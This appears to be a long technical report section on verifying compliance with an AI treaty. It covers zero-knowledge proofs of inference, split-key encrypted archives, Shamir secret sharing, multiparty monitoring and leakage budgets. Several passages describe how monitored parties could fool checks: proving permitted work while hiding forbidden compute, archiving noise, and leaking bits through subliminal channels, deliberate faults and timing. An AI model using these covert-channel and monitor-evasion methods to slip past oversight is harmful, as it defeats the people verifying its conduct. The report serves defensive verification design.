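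FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, does hide them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. According to Solberg, FlashProve has produced proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. One H100 chip processes about 111 tokens a second, and each proof is about 19 megabytes. By default, a proof confirms only the next token after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but less strictly.

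Proving a model's computation still takes far longer than running the model, so a host could not practically prove everything its data center does. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a standard system takes to read the same text. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites reported slowdowns of between about 10 and 1,000 times for two other systems.

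If the inspectorate challenged records at random, only the challenged records would need proofs. In an estimate for exact reruns, Cankaya assumed 3,200 requests a day, each with about 6,000 tokens. At FlashProve's measured speed, two H100 chips could prove that many tokens a day. But Cankaya also assumed a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, which is larger than the one in FlashProve's measurements and would take about a dozen chips if the computation grew in proportion. The real number would probably be higher, because FlashProve's measurements cover texts of only 1,024 tokens and longer texts take more computation per token.

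Checks that require less computation protect less information. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same 7-billion-parameter model. But each check reveals some of the model's weights and intermediate values.

Proofs of training are much less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes for each training step of a small image model, and large models train for many thousands of steps. The paper's own system proves how well a finished model performs on a test. The host commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so it cannot tailor the model to them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. An inspectorate could use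 such a test to decide whether to approve a model, but the test would not show how much computing power the training used.

### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the host has a correct record of a calculation, but, as Song notes, it does not show which chip did the work. A host could run a forbidden project on 9,900 chips and use the other 100 to produce valid proofs about permitted work. The inspectorate would still need the gateway to tie each proof to real traffic, and other monitoring to account for the remaining chips.

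Rounding causes a second problem. Proofs need exact arithmetic, so most systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests on the 32-billion-parameter model, the whole-number version and the original agreed on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. The host therefore could not use this version to prove what the original model had written. It would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, which would change how the data center operates. That might be acceptable, since the whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests.

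Song's system, which is separate from Anthropic's despite its name, checks the original arithmetic instead and tolerates small rounding differences. It proves only a random sample of the steps in each answer. With the default settings, a host could get just under half of the computation wrong every time and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10% would take about 6.6 times as many samples. Song has run the full set of checks only on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, where one proof took 450 seconds.

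Song also notes that if rounding sometimes prevents an honest host from producing a proof, each failure reveals something about the hidden calculation. Enough failures could let an observer distinguish between possible secrets.

The third problem is that whoever checks the equations normally has to know the model's architecture, such as its number of layers and how they connect, because the equations follow that structure. Liang and colleagues assume that the architecture is public. Song's system hides the weights but not the model's rough dimensions, and leaves hiding the type of architecture to future work. AI companies often keep these details secret, and a rival could learn from them even without the weights.

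### Comparison with the guarded room

In the evaluation room, each side trusts its own computers and some simple optical parts. An enclave requires both sides to trust the same manufacturer, and fails if the host can extract a key. Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust in hardware, because the inspectorate can check them on its own computer, but both sides have to trust the software. Researchers have used a computer to check the mathematics behind FlashProve, but have only tested the programs that implement it. A flaw in the masking could leak weights through a 19-megabyte proof, which can carry far more leaked data than a one-word verdict.

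Enclaves are the cheapest of the three to run. Song cites measurements in which enclave mode slowed an H100 by 2.9% under heavy load and by 15.4% when it handled one request at a time. Most of the effort with enclaves goes into legal agreements and code review. A guarded room needs only modest computing power for a small daily sample, but each room needs guards and equipment from several suppliers. Zero-knowledge proofs need many times more computing than the original work, though for a small sample they might still cost less than guarding a room.

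Enclaves are also the most mature option. They are sold commercially and have been tested on one company's secret model, but that test used a single H100, and the largest models need many chips working together. FlashProve is a working prototype for a large model, but nobody has combined it with a gateway or used it to enforce a treaty rule. The evaluation room is still only a proposal, though some of its methods already exist.

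A proof also has to come from the host, which will not prove its own guilt, whereas computers in the room can examine a record and report a violation. If no proof arrives, the inspectorate doesn't know whether the host cheated or its software failed.

For these reasons, proofs seem more useful for shrinking the guarded room than for replacing it. The host could prove most of the challenged records and send only the failures to the room. A small device that both sides had examined could check the proofs on site and release only "valid" or "invalid", so the model's architecture and any badly masked data would stay on site. Since one processor core can check a proof in seconds, this device could be far simpler than computers that rerun the model.

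## Splitting the decryption key between host, inspectorate and third parties

Evaluation rooms, enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs all depend on the host still having its records when a challenge arrives. A host that has deleted them fails the challenge, but nobody can find out what they contained. Splitting a decryption key would allow a complete copy of the records to be stored outside the host's control without letting the inspectorate read it. Nobody has built such an archive for an AI treaty, but the mathematics dates from 1979 and engineers have used it in prototypes for other kinds of evidence.

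### From capture to opening

The equipment at the data center would treat each batch of records in the same way:

1. It encrypts the batch with a new key, typically a random number of 256 bits.
2. It splits the key into shares and sends one to each holder, such as the host, the inspectorate and a neutral state.
3. It erases the key and sends the encrypted batch to storage.
4. If inspectors later need the batch, enough holders send their shares to an agreed place, where a computer rebuilds the key and decrypts the records.

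Whoever controls the computer where the key is rebuilt can read the whole batch. The key holders would therefore do best to rebuild it inside an evaluation room that checks the records and releases only a verdict. Using a new key for each batch also keeps the other batches sealed when one is opened.

### Shamir's method with small numbers

The cryptographer Adi Shamir based the standard way of splitting a key on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point does not. Suppose the key is 5 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The equipment picks a random slope, here 3, and calculates points on the line

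*f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x* (modulo 17).

"Modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The host gets *f*(1) = 8, the inspectorate gets *f*(2) = 11 and the neutral state gets *f*(3) = 14. The key is the value of the line at *x* = 0, which nobody receives.

If the inspectorate and the neutral state combine their shares, they can see that the line rises from 11 to 14 in one step, so its slope is 3. Going back two steps from 11 gives the key, 11 − 6 = 5. The host and the neutral state would see a rise of 6 in two steps, which is the same slope, and going back one step from 8 gives 8 − 3 = 5.

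From its share, the host knows only that the key plus the slope leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. The key could be 5 with a slope of 3, or 12 with a slope of 13, since 25 also leaves a remainder of 8. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and the equipment was equally likely to pick any slope, so the host learns nothing about the key. If the scheme used ordinary positive numbers instead of remainders, a host with a share of 8 could rule out every key above 8.

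For a threshold of three, the equipment uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and higher thresholds need more complicated curves. Real keys need a much larger modulus. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues, 2026) uses 2⁵²¹ − 1, so each share is about 66 bytes. If an AI data center changed keys every second, each holder would accumulate only about 2 gigabytes of shares a year. Each key would open about 40 gigabytes of records at the 100,000-chip site for which the hashing gateway's designers estimated storage.

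### Who can open the records and who can refuse

With *n* shares and a threshold of *k*, any *k* holders can open the records, and any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can prevent this by refusing. Raising the threshold makes it harder to read the records secretly but easier to block access to them.

| Arrangement | Who can open the records | Who can block opening | Who could read them without the host |
|---|---|---|---|
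| Two of two: host and inspectorate | Both together | Either one | Nobody |
| Two of three: host, inspectorate and one neutral party | Any two | Any two | Inspectorate and neutral party |
| Three of five: host, inspectorate and three neutral parties | Any three | Any three | Inspectorate and two neutral parties, or all three neutral parties |
| Four of five: the same holders | Any four | Any two | Inspectorate and all three neutral parties |
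| Inspectorate plus two of three neutral parties | Inspectorate and two neutral parties | Inspectorate, or any two neutral parties | Inspectorate and two neutral parties |

A two-of-two split protects the host best, because the inspectorate cannot read anything without the host's consent. But the host can refuse to open the records that incriminate it, though this would somewhat damage its credibility. In a serious dispute, the inspectorate might be no better off than if the host had kept the records itself.

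Adding a neutral party removes this veto. The inspectorate and the neutral party can open records over the host's objection. The host and the neutral party can also open records that disprove a false accusation, even if the inspectorate would rather keep them closed. In exchange, the host has to accept that the other two could secretly read its records at any time if they had the encrypted copy. This is a lot to ask of a state whose archive includes military prompts, because anyone who accepts a two-of-three arrangement is in effect trusting the other two holders to use their joint power only when they should (Ingemarsson and Simmons, 1991, *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*).

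Adding neutral parties makes such collusion harder, but only if they are independent. Three states in the same alliance may act as one, and holders that store their shares with the same software could lose them in the same attack. A simple threshold also treats all shares alike, so under a three-of-five scheme the three neutral parties could open the archive without the host or the inspectorate.

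*How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) describes "compartmented" schemes that prevent this. In its example, a treaty requires two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team to agree to an action, and extra Americans cannot replace missing Russians. An AI treaty could make the inspectorate one compartment and a group of neutral states another, as in the last row of the table. The host would then have no veto, but it could still keep its own readable copy and use the hashes to prove it genuine. Making the host a separate compartment would restore its veto.

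Simmons also describes schemes in which the holders of the shares learn nothing, even if they all collude, until someone supplies a further, activating piece of information. A treaty council could hold that piece and release it only after a formal vote. The same shares can also yield different keys when combined with different activating pieces, so holders could keep one set of shares for many batches.

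### Lost, false and outdated shares

The records stay readable if no more than *n* − *k* shares are lost. A two-of-two split tolerates no losses, so a single failed disk or burned document would make the records permanently unreadable. Two-of-three tolerates one loss, and three-of-five tolerates two.

A holder could also submit a false share. Suppose the host wants to block an opening without openly refusing, and submits 12 instead of 8. Combined with the inspectorate's 11, this gives a key of 13, which decrypts the records to gibberish. If the neutral state adds its 14, the three points no longer lie on one line, so everyone can tell that a share is wrong but not whose. A fourth holder, with the share *f*(4) = 0, would reveal that the host's share is false, because 11, 14 and 0 lie on one line and 12 does not. More generally, Simmons cites a construction that recovers the right key from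 *k* + 2*s* shares even if *s* of them are false. It would be simpler for the equipment to sign each share when it splits the key, so that a false one would fail the signature check.

Shares that stay the same for years give a thief time to collect them one by one. The holders can prevent this by adding a random line that passes through zero, such as 4*x*, to the original one. The shares change from 8, 11 and 14 to 12, 2 and 9, but the key is still 5. If a thief stole the host's old share, 8, and later the inspectorate's new one, 2, combining them would give 14 instead of 5. Renewal does not help if the thief gets two shares from the same period, or if holders fail to destroy their old shares.

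*EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that runs AI models and encrypts users' data under split keys. The service changes keys on a schedule or after a security incident, issues new shares, and does not rebuild retired keys. An archive of evidence, however, would have to keep old keys recoverable for as long as the treaty required. After that, the holders could make every copy of an encrypted batch unreadable by destroying enough shares of its key, which would be two shares under a two-of-three split. Each holder would have to trust that the others had destroyed theirs.

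### Generating the key

Splitting a key is pointless if one side already knows it. If the inspectorate supplied the equipment that picked the keys, it could program the equipment to produce a sequence that looked random but was predictable to the inspectorate. Ingemarsson and Simmons note that international applications usually lack a party everyone trusts, and they propose a method that does not need one.

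Each participant secretly chooses a random number, and the key is the sum of these numbers modulo a fixed number, here 17. If the host picks 4, the inspectorate 6 and the neutral state 12, the sum is 22 and the key is 5. As long as one participant chooses at random and keeps its number secret, the others cannot predict the key.

At this point all three would have to cooperate to recover the key. To make any two of them enough, each participant splits its own number between the other two. The host might give 15 to the inspectorate and 6 to the neutral state, because 15 + 6 = 21, which is 4 modulo 17. If the host later refuses to cooperate, the other two can still recover the key, but only together. They add these pieces to get the host's 4, then add their own 6 and 12 to get the key.

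Ingemarsson and Simmons acknowledge that their protocol stops participants from gaining extra power but not from weakening the others. The host could hand out 15 and 7, and nobody would notice until they needed the key. The participants could generate more keys than they need, rebuild a random selection as a test, and discard those. They could also require each participant to commit to its pieces in advance.

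### Proving that the archive holds the real records

Encrypted data look like random noise, so a host that controlled the encryption could fill the archive with actual noise. If the records were hashed when captured, as in the gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues, anyone who later opened a batch would find that it did not match its hash. But by then the real records might be gone, so the inspectorate would know that the host had cheated but not what it had hidden.

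The two sides therefore need to check the encryption while the original records still exist. They could adapt the gateway's method of comparing processors. A processor trusted by the host and another trusted by the inspectorate would both encrypt the same batch with the same key, and the batch would go into the archive only if the two results matched. The host could not substitute noise, because it would not match the output of the inspectorate's processor.

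Comparing the results also protects the host from messages hidden in the encrypted data. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, showed how an innocent-looking message can carry a secret one. In the simplest version, a message has two valid encrypted forms that both decrypt to the same text. The sender picks one form to signal a zero and the other to signal a one, and someone who can read the message still sees nothing unusual. Some signature schemes can hide far more, and in one that Simmons analyzed, a third of the transmitted bits could carry hidden information. An inspectorate's processor could smuggle out pieces of a model in a similar way. To prevent this, the two sides would have to jointly fix every random number used in the encryption, so that there is only one correct result.

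If duplicate encryption proved too expensive, inspectors could open a random sample of batches in the evaluation room soon after capture. That would catch a host that regularly archived noise but would probably miss one that did so for a single afternoon. A zero-knowledge proof that each encrypted batch matched its hash would catch both, but it would require much more computation.

### How Sandia split the power to authenticate

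Sandia National Laboratories worked on a related problem for nuclear test bans. In the late 1970s, during negotiations on further limits to underground tests, it fielded an unattended seismic station, according to its *Verification of Arms Control Treaties*. A country monitoring a test ban would want such stations on the other side's territory and would need to know that the host had not altered the readings. Ordinary encryption could ensure this, but the host would then be forwarding messages from a foreign device on its own soil without being able to read them.

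The solution was "authentication without secrecy". The station encrypts each message with one key, and the host receives a different key that can decrypt messages but not create them. The host can therefore read everything before passing it on. In Simmons's example, each message is a 48-bit reading followed by 16 zeros. The monitoring side accepts a message only if it decrypts to something ending in those zeros, so a random forgery would have a one in 65,536 chance of being accepted.

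This satisfied the two parties but not outsiders. The side that installed the station's secret key could also use it to fabricate evidence of a test, so a guilty host could claim that the evidence against it was fabricated. In 1988 Simmons presented a solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, which chains together two or more private authentication channels. Each participant needs to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can produce an undetectable forgery unless all the participants collude, and no participant acting alone can undermine the others' confidence. A third party judging a dispute therefore has logical grounds to accept the data as genuine.

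Simmons split the power to authenticate data, but all participants could read the data at all times, which is acceptable for seismic readings but not for prompts or model weights. Later work on monitoring also kept authenticity separate from secrecy. Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommends public-key authentication, which lets many countries check data without being able to forge them. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes a device that signs sensor data so that the host can review and redact them before the inspectors receive them, and the inspectors can still trust that the rest is authentic.

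An encrypted AI archive would need to divide both the power to decrypt records and the power to sign them. If the inspectorate alone signed the batches, a host confronted with incriminating records could claim that the inspectorate had forged them. That claim would be much harder to believe if the host's equipment, the inspectorate's and a neutral party's all signed each batch.

### A prototype that opens video by vote

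Coşkun and colleagues built a similar system for surveillance cameras. Software scans the video for signs of violence. When it detects a possible incident, the system saves the clip, encrypts it with a new key, splits the key by Shamir's method, and deletes the readable copy. Each member of a voting body gets one share, encrypted so that only that member can use it.

To open a clip, members vote through expiring links, confirm their identity with a one-time code, and sign their votes. The system rebuilds the key only if a strict majority approves (two of three members, or three of five). It also logs each step from detection to decryption.

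The best version of the detector classified 93.5% of test clips correctly, but only 82.8% of those from one of the three datasets. Encryption makes false alarms less harmful, because a clip saved by mistake stays unreadable unless a majority votes to open it. It doesn't help with missed incidents, because the system never records them. An AI inspectorate could not rely on a detector to decide what to save, since it would need old records most when its alarms had failed. It would have to save everything in encrypted form, or at least a random sample.

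Coşkun and colleagues present the prototype as a feasibility demonstration. They note that a majority of members can still collude, that attackers can trick members into revealing their one-time codes, and that the logs need separate protection. The encryption also has no built-in check for tampering. Rival states would face a further problem because a single computer service encrypts the clips and later rebuilds the keys. Whoever ran it could copy the video before encryption or keep a key after a vote. A treaty version would need the joint key generation and duplicate processors described above.

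### Computing a verdict without decrypting

Computers holding shares can also calculate an answer without anyone rebuilding the records. Suppose a treaty limits the combined training at two data centers, and their secret totals are 5 and 4 units. The host splits the 5 into shares of 8, 11 and 14, as before. It splits the 4 with the line 4 + 2*x*, which gives 6, 8 and 10. Three computers each receive one share of each total and add them, getting 14, 2 and 7 modulo 17. Any two of these sums are enough to recover the combined total, 9, but no computer sees either site's total.

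Multiplication is harder because multiplying two lines produces a parabola, which takes three shares to recover instead of two. The computers have to exchange extra messages to bring the threshold back to two. They also need extra messages to check whether a total exceeds a limit, because they first have to convert their shares of the number into shares of each of its binary digits.

Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring*, use these methods for continuous checks. In each round, the monitored system splits its latest data into shares and sends them to several computers. The computers combine the new shares with a running record, which they also hold only as shares, and test whether the system has broken the rule. They reconstruct only one bit, which shows whether there was a violation. The process stops at the first violation, so the answers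 together reveal only when it happened.

In one test, three computers monitored an imaginary office building with two types of employees, checking that the number of one type inside never fell below the number of the other. With 1,000 doors, each round took 0.18 seconds. A test that tracked 1,000 software locks took 1.27 seconds and used about 3.6 megabytes of data per round. An earlier cryptographic method needed at least 18 seconds for comparable checks.

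These results depend on assumptions that rival states might not accept. In the tested setup, any two of the three computers could reconstruct the data by pooling their shares. The security proofs also assume that every computer follows the protocol, even if its owner tries to learn more than it should. A hostile state could alter its computer's shares to change the verdict. And if the host enters false numbers, the result will be false even if the computers work correctly, so the scheme would still need hashes or meters to tie the numbers to real activity.

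The method suits rules that can be checked by counting, such as a limit on training. Rerunning a large model is much harder. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), citing work published between 2019 and 2023, reports that even the best methods for running AI models on encrypted or split data made them about 100 times slower. That slowdown would rule out checking everything, but it might be tolerable for a small daily sample.

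A related technique, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate on encrypted data. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) proposes using it to check the actions of AI agents, so that an outside auditor never sees the readable data or holds a decryption key. The auditor's answer is also encrypted, and only the controller that decides whether the agent may act can decrypt it. In a treaty, that arrangement would leave the host to decrypt and announce the verdict on itself. Splitting the key between the host, the inspectorate and a neutral party would let them decrypt the answer together.

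### Which AI proposals use split keys

No AI treaty proposal appears to describe in detail an archive of monitoring data encrypted under split keys. The closest designs come from commercial and decentralized AI services. EigenAI encrypts records of AI requests under split keys and decrypts them only inside an enclave, where it reruns the requests. Outside auditors can check the hashes without reading the records. This design resembles what a treaty would need, but it relies on enclaves, which a host with physical access could attack.

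*TRUST* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for auditing the reasoning of AI models. The system encrypts each step of the reasoning with a different key and gives an auditor only the keys for an assigned step and the steps leading directly to it. A threshold scheme protects the distribution of the keys. In a treaty archive, this method could let inspectors open one suspicious conversation without exposing everything else the data center processed in the same second.

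Several governance proposals divide control over model weights, training runs or chip rules rather than monitoring data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that AI chips could encrypt a model's weights during training, so that nobody could deploy the model until an oversight body released the key. It mentions, as a more advanced option, requiring several parties to act together to decrypt the weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists proposals for several parties to jointly control whether a training run can start. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes letting a group of states set the rules that security processors enforce on AI chips. Its companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), argues that requiring the states' signatures for new rules would give them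 a lasting say in how others use AI. This arrangement divides the power to make rules, as Simmons divided the power to authenticate data, but it does not keep any records secret.

Scher and Thiergart describe a host that encrypts a full declaration at the start and decrypts parts of it later, but the host alone holds the key. Cankaya's system uses hashes and computers trusted by three different parties, without split keys.

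### Whether encrypted records should leave the site

Cankaya, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rules out moving confidential data off site, "not even in encrypted form". This excludes the most useful version of a split-key archive, in which the encrypted records are kept where the host cannot reach them.

The restriction makes sense because a host can never take back an encrypted copy once it has left, and Cankaya argues that there is practically no tolerance for leaks to the inspectorate. A rival could store the copy for decades while it tried to steal or buy enough shares of the key, or waited for someone to break the encryption. Simmons notes that many secret-sharing schemes are secure against unlimited computing power, but this guarantee covers only the key, not the cipher that encrypts the records. The parties could avoid relying on a cipher by splitting the records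 instead of the key, as Karimi and colleagues do, but each holder would then have to store as much data as the original archive.

Moving the data would also make the data center harder to monitor. Under the gateway designers' deliberately wasteful assumptions, a site with 100,000 chips would send out about 320 gigabits of encrypted records a second, enough to fill more than three large data center links. Compression would greatly reduce this, but the site would still send out a constant stream of random-looking data. A host could easily hide the results of secret work in that stream unless inspectors could check every bit of it.

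On the other hand, a host that keeps the only copy can destroy it after a challenge or in a staged accident, or expel the inspectors and seize the building. An encrypted copy abroad would survive all of these, and under a two-of-three split the inspectorate and the neutral party could still open it. Moving records would also let several data centers share an evaluation room. Cankaya leaves open which transfer method the responsible authorities would accept, and names such transfers as a key challenge in a report on an AI verification workshop.

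A treaty could limit the data that leaves the host country to a small, encrypted daily sample of records that the inspectorate picks from the hashes. The duplicate processors could check a sample this small thoroughly, and a rival that eventually broke the encryption would get only a tiny fraction of the host's work. But the host could still destroy everything outside the sample.

The parties could instead keep the full encrypted archive in a jointly guarded vault on the host's territory and store the neutral party's key shares abroad. The inspectorate and the neutral party could not secretly read the records, because they would need the host's cooperation to get the archive out of the vault. The host could still destroy the archive by force, but the other parties would notice.

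## How much each design limits the damage of a breach

Stealing a readable archive exposes everything in it at once, but a thief who takes encrypted records also needs key shares held elsewhere to read them. The host holds most of the secrets under every design, so what a thief could take from the host also matters. Nobody has built any of these systems for an AI treaty, so the comparison below is based on how each would work, not on experience with attacks.

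| What the inspectorate holds | A thief breaks into the inspectorate alone | A thief breaks into one host alone | A thief breaks into both | What stays exposed at the inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable archive | All records from every host | That host's weights, current work and any records it keeps | Everything in both places | Everything, including timing and volume |
| Encrypted archive with split keys | Encrypted records and one key share per batch | The same as above, plus the host's key shares | All of that host's archived records, under a two-of-two or two-of-three split | Time and size of each batch |
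| Hashes only | Hashes, plus any records short enough to guess | Weights, current work and the full archive kept for challenges | The host's records, with hashes that prove them genuine | Traffic volume over time, and any labels on the hashes |
| Verdicts only | Past verdicts and alarms | Weights, current work and any records awaiting a check | The host's records, and which of them raised alarms | Which sites raised alarms, and when |
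| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs, commitments and usually the model's architecture | Weights and the records behind the proofs | Little more than from the host alone | Number and timing of proofs |

Only a readable archive lets a single break-in expose every monitored state. With a split-key archive that needs two of three shares, two break-ins can expose them all if the same neutral party holds shares for all the hosts. A thief with shares from the inspectorate and one host can open only that host's records, but a thief with shares from the inspectorate and the neutral party can open everyone's. Using a different neutral party for each host would prevent this.

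Stolen hashes are of little use to a thief if each covers enough unpredictable text. Under Cankaya and colleagues' assumptions, even a thousand Bitcoin-mining chips could guess only about eight likely tokens in a month, one token more than a single chip could. But hashes can make a theft of prompts from the host more damaging, because a thief who also has the signed hashes can prove that the prompts are real. Without that proof, the host could dismiss them as forgeries.

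Hashes also reveal how busy a site is. If each one covers 100 packets, a thief can count them to see when traffic rises or stops. The host could hide this by sending dummy packets during quiet periods, though it would then have to store those too. A list of past alarms would show a rival what the monitoring equipment detects. By comparing the list with its own tests, the rival could work out what the equipment misses. It could also publish an unexplained alarm to embarrass a host that had done nothing wrong.

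Under all five arrangements, the inspectorate would probably know where the sites are, how many chips they contain and where the taps and cameras are. Baker and colleagues note that an adversary could use such declarations to choose military targets. They add that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Detailed floor plans would be more useful to a saboteur, but hosts could keep those on their own premises, as nuclear inspection rules already allow.

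### The odds of a break-in

Suppose each holder of records or key shares has a 5% chance of a break-in each year, independently of the others. A readable archive then has a 5% yearly chance of exposure. With a two-of-two split, a thief must get into both holders, and the chance is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. With a two-of-three split, the thief can succeed against exactly two holders, in three possible combinations, or against all three:

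3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.73%.

The 5% is an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the thief can also get the encrypted records. It also treats breaches of different holders as independent, which they may not be if the holders share software or a supplier. If one percentage point of each holder's 5% comes from a flaw that lets a thief into all of them at once, the chance of exposure cannot fall below 1%, however many holders there are.

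| Arrangement | One year, independent break-ins | One year, with the shared flaw | Ten years, independent, new shares every year | Ten years, independent, same shares throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable archive | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Two-of-two split | 0.25% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 16% |
| Two-of-three split | 0.73% | 1.5% | 7.0% | 35% |
| Three-of-five split | 0.12% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 32% |

Moving from two-of-three to three-of-five cuts the yearly risk by about five-sixths with independent holders, but by less than a third with the shared flaw. If every break-in came from the shared flaw, splitting the key would not help, and the risk would be 5% again. Using different software and suppliers should therefore come before adding more holders. Renewing the shares matters just as much, because a two-of-three split whose shares stay the same for ten years is only slightly safer than a readable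 archive.

According to *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019), threshold schemes can stay secure even if an attacker controls some of their components, and can remove single points of failure in both technology and staff. But the report also warns that real implementations differ from the ideal algorithms in ways that attackers can exploit. If all the holders run the same implementation, one such difference could expose every share.

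An intruder may want to destroy evidence instead of reading it. If each holder has a 5% yearly chance of losing its share, a two-of-two archive has a 9.75% chance of becoming unreadable, because losing either share is enough. For a two-of-three archive, the chance is again 0.73%. A two-of-two split is safer than two-of-three against theft but much more vulnerable to sabotage. A three-of-five split is safer than both on each count, with a 0.12% chance of theft and the same chance of loss, as long as its holders are independent.

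These figures cover only the archive. The host may also keep a readable copy, which a thief could read without a key. If the host has the same 5% chance of a break-in, its records face that risk even if the inspectorate holds nothing. A readable archive at the inspectorate would raise the total risk to 9.75%. A two-of-three split would raise it to only about 5.24%, because it adds risk only if a thief breaks into the inspectorate and the neutral party but not the host. A two-of-two split or well-made hashes would add almost nothing. Once the inspectorate has given up its readable archive, better security at the host would reduce the risk far more than a more elaborate split.

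### How much a verdict can carry

An answer chosen from four options carries at most two bits, so 10,000 answers carry at most 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. That is far too little to hold a model's weights, but it is enough for about 400 words of English, which could list passwords or describe a new training method.

Honest verdicts reveal much less than the maximum, because inspectors can usually predict them. If one record in 1,000 raises an alarm, each yes-or-no verdict carries about 0.011 bits on average, and 10,000 verdicts carry about 114 bits.

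The maximum matters when somebody designs the questions to extract a secret. In Rowstron's example, the questioner asks whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then asks about the second bit, and so on. A 256-bit key would take 256 questions. Rowstron argues that a limit of 40 questions per session makes stealing such a key infeasible, but this is true only within a single session. At one bit per question, seven sessions would be enough, so the limit has to cover all sessions together.

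A thief who took over the inspectorate's computers could ask such questions too. In Rowstron's design, the program inside the enclave counts the questions, so the thief could not raise the limit from the inspectorate's side but could still ask any questions that remained.

Longer answers are riskier. Baker and colleagues note that leaking a large model or a full dataset might take terabytes, far more than a single bit, but they warn that even a few kilobytes of output could leak algorithms or small amounts of training data or prompts. If an evaluation room could output a paragraph describing each suspicious record, half a dozen findings would reach that size.

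The timing of an answer can also carry information. If an answer could arrive at any second within 20 minutes, its timing could carry about 10 bits, five times as much as a choice among four answers. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this into the prototype.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the host check the content of the output as well as its length. If the host knows which tests the inspectorate will run, it may be able to predict the correct result and notice any deviation. The evaluation room would detect such a deviation automatically, because a message hidden in one cluster's verdict would cause a mismatch.

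### Deliberate faults as signals

A mismatch between the clusters can leak information. Suppose somebody has secretly programmed the inspectorate's cluster to signal whether a military prompt it processes mentions a certain submarine. If the prompt mentions it, the cluster calculates a wrong verdict, so the clusters disagree and nothing leaves the room. If not, the cluster works normally and the verdict comes out. Inspectors outside can tell whether the prompt mentions the submarine by whether they receive a verdict.

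Cankaya, citing earlier work by Yen and Joye, counts this as one bit per fault. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a tolerable fault rate, above which they would suspect the device. Even a few bits could matter, because the clusters work directly on the host's weights and customer data.

Counting one bit per fault underestimates the possible leak if inspectors can see which check failed. With 3,200 separate verdicts a day, choosing which one to spoil can convey about 11.6 bits. If a treaty allowed five unexplained faults a year, a cluster rigged to leak data could encode about 94 bits in their positions among the year's 1.2 million checks, enough for a random 14-character password. If the room released only one combined verdict a day, the same five faults could carry about 36 bits. An agreed limit should therefore cover the number of bits that faults could carry as well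 as the number of faults.

A host can use the same trick to smuggle out the results of secret work. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 genuine hardware failures a day. A host that faked failures at that rate could encode up to 13 bits in the point at which each one cut off an answer, or about a kilobit a day in total. They suggest that the gateway could add its own fake failures, which outsiders could not tell from real ones.

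An evaluation room could use this idea by withholding some correct verdicts at random. Inspectors would then be less sure whether a missing verdict was a signal. Neither side should control which verdicts are withheld, because the host would choose the incriminating ones. The two sides could instead select them by combining random numbers from both, as the gateway does, and release the withheld verdicts later in a batch.

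### Setting a leakage budget

Under a leakage budget, the two sides would agree on the total number of bits that checks could reveal in a given period, then deduct the most each check could reveal. A check with four possible answers would use two bits, plus an allowance for possible faults and variations in timing. When the budget ran out, checks would stop until the next period or until both sides agreed to extend it. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from technical failures and retries would be acceptable, if any.

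The budget depends heavily on how the room reports its results. Separate yes-or-no verdicts on 3,200 records a day could carry 400 bytes a day, or 146 kilobytes a year. A single daily verdict for all of them could carry only 365 bits a year, or about 46 bytes, but inspectors would not know which record had failed. The room could also identify the failed record, but only on days when there was one. Five such days a year, with one bad record each, would add about 58 bits. Inspectors would lose little useful information, and the total would still be less than a thousandth of what separate verdicts could carry.

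The closest available test of a leakage budget is in a different setting, described in *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026), where AI systems answer questions about private documents with help from a cloud model. A ledger limits how far the private documents can shift an answer from what a model would have written without them. The researchers planted a secret code in the documents and asked questions designed to extract it. Without a budget, the code appeared in 46 of 48 answers. With a budget of about 23 bits per answer, it never appeared, and answers to ordinary questions were almost as accurate as before.

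The experiment suggests that a budget can block a specific secret without making a system useless. But it limited each answer separately, and an inspectorate could ask many questions over the years. Longer answers also used more of the budget. Step-by-step solutions to math problems took about 75 to 104 bits on average, so a budget large enough for short verdicts could be too small for explanations.

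A budget in bits also protects secrets according to their size, regardless of their importance. It protects model weights very well because they are enormous, and it gives some protection to an algorithm that takes a page to describe. It gives no protection to a fact that fits in one answer, so only limits on the questions can protect that fact.

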